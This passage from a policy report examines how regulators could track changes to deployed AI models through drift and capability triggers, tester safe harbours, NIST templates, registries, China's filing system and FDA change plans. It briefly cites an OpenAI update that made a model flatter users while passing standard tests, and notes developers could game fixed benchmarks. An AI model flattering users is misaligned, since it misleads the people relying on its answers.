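- The component trigger applies if the developer changes a part of the system around the weights, such as the prompt, a filter, a routing rule, a tool or the amount of computation allowed per answer. The developer must log the change within a fixed period.

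The limits in the paper are illustrative, as are those in the following example, whose results are invented. Suppose a developer retrains a model to sound friendlier and rewrites its system prompt.

| What the developer checks | Before | After | Illustrative limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average benchmark score | 71% | 73% | 5 points | No new duty |
| Harmful requests refused | 96% | 89% | 5 points | Capability trigger: repeat the safety evaluation |
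| Answers in the required format | 98% | 94% | 3 points | Drift trigger: update the documents |
| System prompt | Version 14 | Version 15 | Any change | Component trigger: log the change within seven days |

The developer has to repeat the safety evaluation because the updated model refuses fewer harmful requests, even though its benchmark score is slightly better. If the refusal rate had fallen only to 93 per cent, the developer would have had to provide new documents and a log entry but not repeat the full evaluation.

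The proposal's component trigger omits the most important kind of change, retraining, because it covers only the system around the weights. A developer could therefore retrain a model without disclosing it, as long as the results stayed within the other two limits. The OpenAI update that made its model flatter users might have gone undisclosed, since it did well on the company's standard tests. OpenAI would have had to log its emergency change to the prompt, but perhaps not the retraining that made it necessary. Adding the weights to the list of components would close this gap with very little extra work.

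Any drift limit also has to allow for chance, since 7 per cent of one GPT-3.5 snapshot's answers changed when Chen and colleagues repeated their questions. A 5 per cent limit would have required OpenAI to revise its documents for a model that had not changed. A faulty server can also make answers worse without a planned update. To catch such faults, someone would have to run the tests continuously on the service that customers use.

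Developers could game any fixed set of questions by training the model to do well on it. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders private ones, but acknowledge that this would only reduce the problem. Developers would also have to run the old snapshot on each new set of questions to keep the results comparable.

The capability trigger could delay urgent repairs. It applies to any significant change in refusals, so a filter that blocked a newly discovered attack could set it off by making the system refuse more. If the developer had to finish a full evaluation before installing the filter, users would be exposed for longer. A rule could let the developer install the filter immediately and complete the evaluation within, say, 30 days. The log entry would cause no delay, because the developer could write it afterwards.

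Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist the proposal because it would raise their costs and expose them to more audits. Full evaluations would burden small companies most, so a regulator could reserve them for the largest developers and require only the log from everyone else. The triggers also work best for hosted models, because a developer cannot know how people have changed a model once they have downloaded its weights.

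### Protection for testers

Outsiders cannot check whether a model has drifted if its developer's terms forbid them to test it. Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a fixed period. Similar protections already exist in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower law.

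If testers had to notify the developer before a test, a company could more easily send only the test questions to the genuine model. If testers instead notified the developer after the test but before publication, the developer could still point out mistakes.

The safe harbour's ban on commercial aims would exclude some of the people with the most at stake. A company that pays for Cohere's API has a commercial reason to check whether the model has changed, so Cohere's ban on benchmarking would still apply to it. A broader safe harbour could let any customer test the service it buys, while still letting developers ban the use of a model's output to train a competitor. It would also have to stop developers from closing testers' accounts, since closing an account is quicker and cheaper than suing.

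### The NIST draft and the route to an ISO standard

A common template could make developers' documents easier to compare. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, argued for one in *AI System Disclosures* (2024). It noted that Meta had broken down the training data for its first LLaMA model by source, with 67 per cent from a single collection, but described the data for Llama 2 only as a "new mix" from public sources. Readers could not tell whether such a difference reflected the models or an executive's decision to disclose less.

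Another US agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a draft template in July 2026. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out what a public document about a dataset or model should contain. The document, NIST AI 300-1, is a "zero draft", a text that NIST prepares for others to turn into a standard. NIST asked for comments by 16 September and intends to submit a finished version to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the joint AI subcommittee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. INCITS/AI would have to propose it and the subcommittee accept it before ISO's usual negotiations could begin. Companies could choose whether to follow any resulting standard.

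The model template has eight main fields, and only the first, which identifies the model, is compulsory. A developer could therefore comply without publishing any test results. But the compulsory field must contain enough information to show "whether a given model is the one described". OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 would arguably not meet this requirement, because it does not name the dated snapshot that produced the results.

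The draft also includes more detailed "default profiles" for datasets and models, which are less strict about model versions than about dataset versions.

| Item | Dataset available to outsiders | Model available to outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version identifier | Required | Recommended |
| Release date | Required | Recommended |
| Cryptographic signature | Optional | Optional |
| Log of changes | Optional | Optional |
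| Version number of the document itself | Required | Required |

A developer that followed the model profile would have to number every edition of its model card but not necessarily the model itself. This is hard to justify, because a numbered card is of little use to a customer who cannot tell which model it describes. But anyone may write a stricter profile. An association of hospitals, for example, could require each model to have a version identifier, a change log and the names of any earlier models it was derived from, and its members could refuse to buy models that lack this information.

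A stricter profile would be harder to write for the deployed system. Amironesei and Dunietz define a model as its architecture and parameters, so the template does not cover the filters that check the model's output. They left out whole systems because they judged current practice too immature to standardize, and they asked reviewers how to include more components. As drafted, the standard would not have required Anthropic to document the prompt change that made Claude Code worse.

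Developers may omit proprietary information, and Amironesei and Dunietz warn that longer documents are harder to keep current. They also expect people to trust a model more if they know its developer went through a documentation process, even if they never see the document. If so, that would be a poor result by O'Neill's standard, because people would trust the developer more without being better able to judge whether it deserved their trust.

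### AI Model Facts

A much shorter document might be enough for ordinary users. Twilio, a communications company, has designed an "AI nutrition label" modelled on food labels. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault proposes a similar fact sheet on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that stands to gain if the law requires little of the start-ups it invests in.

Perault suggests six items:

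- the date when the model's training data ends
- its release date
- the languages it supports
- the location of the company's headquarters
- links to the terms of service
- results on well-established benchmarks

The developer would publish the sheet with each new model and correct it after learning that "a material component has changed or is incorrect". Perault includes the release date partly because people are often unsure whether they are using a developer's latest model. But the list does not include an identifier or the date of the last change. If both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had had accurate fact sheets, a user could have distinguished them only by release date.

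Perault argues that detailed disclosure rules favour large companies, which can hire lawyers to check that every statement is correct. A start-up may not have a general counsel and could face different rules in every state. This objection is fair for long risk assessments but weak for a requirement to state a version number. It is also weaker against laws such as SB 53, which cover only frontier models.

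Perault also raises a constitutional objection. American courts generally allow the government to compel commercial disclosures if they are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court blocked a California law that required social media companies to report on their moderation policies, because the reports would have made them express opinions on disputed subjects. A rule requiring developers to predict catastrophic risks might face the same challenge. A snapshot's name and the date of a change are plain facts, so a versioning rule should be among the easiest to defend in court.

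The fact sheet would apply only to developers of base models. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model often cannot know how the original developer trained it, so Perault would exempt the start-up. But the start-up knows which model it used and how it changed that model. Without that information, a customer could read an accurate fact sheet about the base model and still know little about the altered version in the app.

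### A national registry

Governments could also require developers to register their models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) compares such a registry with existing ones for drugs, chemicals and nuclear materials. Before releasing a powerful model to the public, a developer would give the government the model's name, size, training compute and test results, and describe its training data and how the company protects it from theft. The developer would not need the government's approval to release the model. The researchers oppose licensing for now because they consider safety tests too immature to support it.

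McKernon and colleagues suggest including a model if its developer used at least 10^26 operations or 10^14 tokens to train it, or if it uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time when it runs. The compute threshold would be only 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on data from dangerous fields, such as biological weapons, or shown to make work in those fields easier.

McKernon and colleagues propose registering models in families, because developers often release many versions of a model. GPT-3 began as eight models and had grown to at least fifty by 2024. A developer would submit a full new entry only if a version exceeded the most capable members of its family by, for example, 20 per cent in size, compute, training data or a dangerous ability. For smaller changes, it would report only the new version's name. McKernon and colleagues would also require a new registration after a fixed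 time, which they give as two years in one passage and three in another. Developers would review every entry twice a year.

Developers could avoid the 20 per cent rule through a series of smaller increases if the registry compares each version only with the one before. A developer that made a model 10 per cent larger five times in a row would never have to submit a new full entry, although the last version would be 61 per cent larger than the first (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61). If the registry instead compares each version with the last full entry, the developer would have to submit a new one after the second increase, which brings the total to 21 per cent.

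A registry based on size and compute would also miss changes in behaviour. The update that made GPT-4o more flattering probably changed each of these measures by far less than 20 per cent, so OpenAI would have had to register only a name for it. Even that would have been an improvement, because the government would have known that a new version existed.

McKernon and colleagues would give the public less information than the government. They want to keep sensitive registry entries confidential, since details of a model's design could help competitors or people who want to misuse it. They also propose fining developers a percentage of their annual turnover for failing to register, and requiring companies that use a powerful model to verify its registration. Companies could do that only if they could look up at least the names of registered models. The government could publish the names, dates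 and aliases and keep the technical descriptions secret.

### China's filing system

China has run a public filing system for algorithms for several years. The rules, translated by DigiChina as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), require filings for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, including those that generate content. Within ten working days of starting such a service, a provider must file its name, the type of algorithm, the area of use and its own assessment of the algorithm, among other details. If the materials are complete, the authorities publish the filing and issue a number, which the provider must display with a link to the published information.

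Generative AI services that can influence public opinion must also complete a separate filing process for large models. According to a guide from Guangzhou's city government, the provincial internet regulator forwards each application to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Apps that only call a model already on file need a simpler registration. By 30 June 2025, the authorities had registered 439 generative AI services and 233 such apps, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). They announced another 72 services and 49 apps for March and April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

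Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* explains that these products must prominently display the name of the model and its filing or registration number. The American proposals do not guarantee users this information. With it, someone using a shopping app can see which company's model the app relies on. But the number is assigned to a service, so it could stay the same when the provider replaces the snapshot behind it.

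A provider must report any change to its filed information within ten working days. A new name or area of use clearly counts as a change. The rules, as translated by DigiChina, do not make clear whether retraining does, although it arguably must be reported if it makes the provider's assessment of the algorithm out of date. Even if retraining counts, the deadline is long for this industry. DeepSeek replaced V3.1-Terminus after one week, so it could have withdrawn the model before its report was due.

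A Chinese national standard in force since November 2025 deals with updates more directly. It requires providers to have a procedure for repeating their own safety assessments after "important model updates and upgrades", according to the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The clause does not define "important", so providers have much the same discretion as large developers in California. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the standard. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts, because companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

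The penalties in the filing rules are also small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, although the authorities can suspend updates to its service. McKernon and colleagues note that the system was designed mainly to control the influence of algorithms on public opinion. This explains why providers file so much about content and so little about versions. Another country could adopt the public list and the displayed number without the censorship.

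### Plans for future changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to regulate software that keeps changing. Manufacturers of medical devices normally need its permission again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let them submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

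In a plan for AI software, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells a program that looks for tumours in lung scans and plans to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. The plan might require every new version to find at least 90 per cent of tumours and correctly clear at least 85 per cent of healthy patients. The company could send a version that scored 93 and 86 per cent straight to hospitals, but not one that scored 93 and 82 per cent, even if it considered that version better overall. If the company wanted the program to look for heart disease too, it would have to apply again.

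This arrangement answers two objections to disclosure rules. The manufacturer can release an improvement quickly because the FDA has already examined the method, and it cannot choose which results matter after seeing them. Under SB 53, by contrast, a large developer does not need a regulator's approval for its test of what counts as a substantial modification. The FDA also runs a database of device identifiers that records models and versions, as McKernon and colleagues point out, so hospitals can check which version they have.

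Abraham and Bucknall cite medical devices, along with aviation and pharmaceuticals, as evidence that a fast-changing industry can operate under formal rules about changes, though they do not claim that the risks are the same. The comparison holds best for an AI system with a single task, or for a narrow promise about a general model, such as a minimum rate of refusing harmful requests. A developer could write such a promise into a plan and test every new version against it.

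The comparison with medical devices holds less well for everything else a chatbot does. The lung program's errors are easy to define, but OpenAI's staff did not think to require a test for flattery before April 2025, and a plan they wrote would probably have omitted it too. The FDA can keep a device off the market if the manufacturer's plan is too vague, but no American regulator has to approve a general chatbot before its release. For now, only the developer would judge whether its plan was strict enough.
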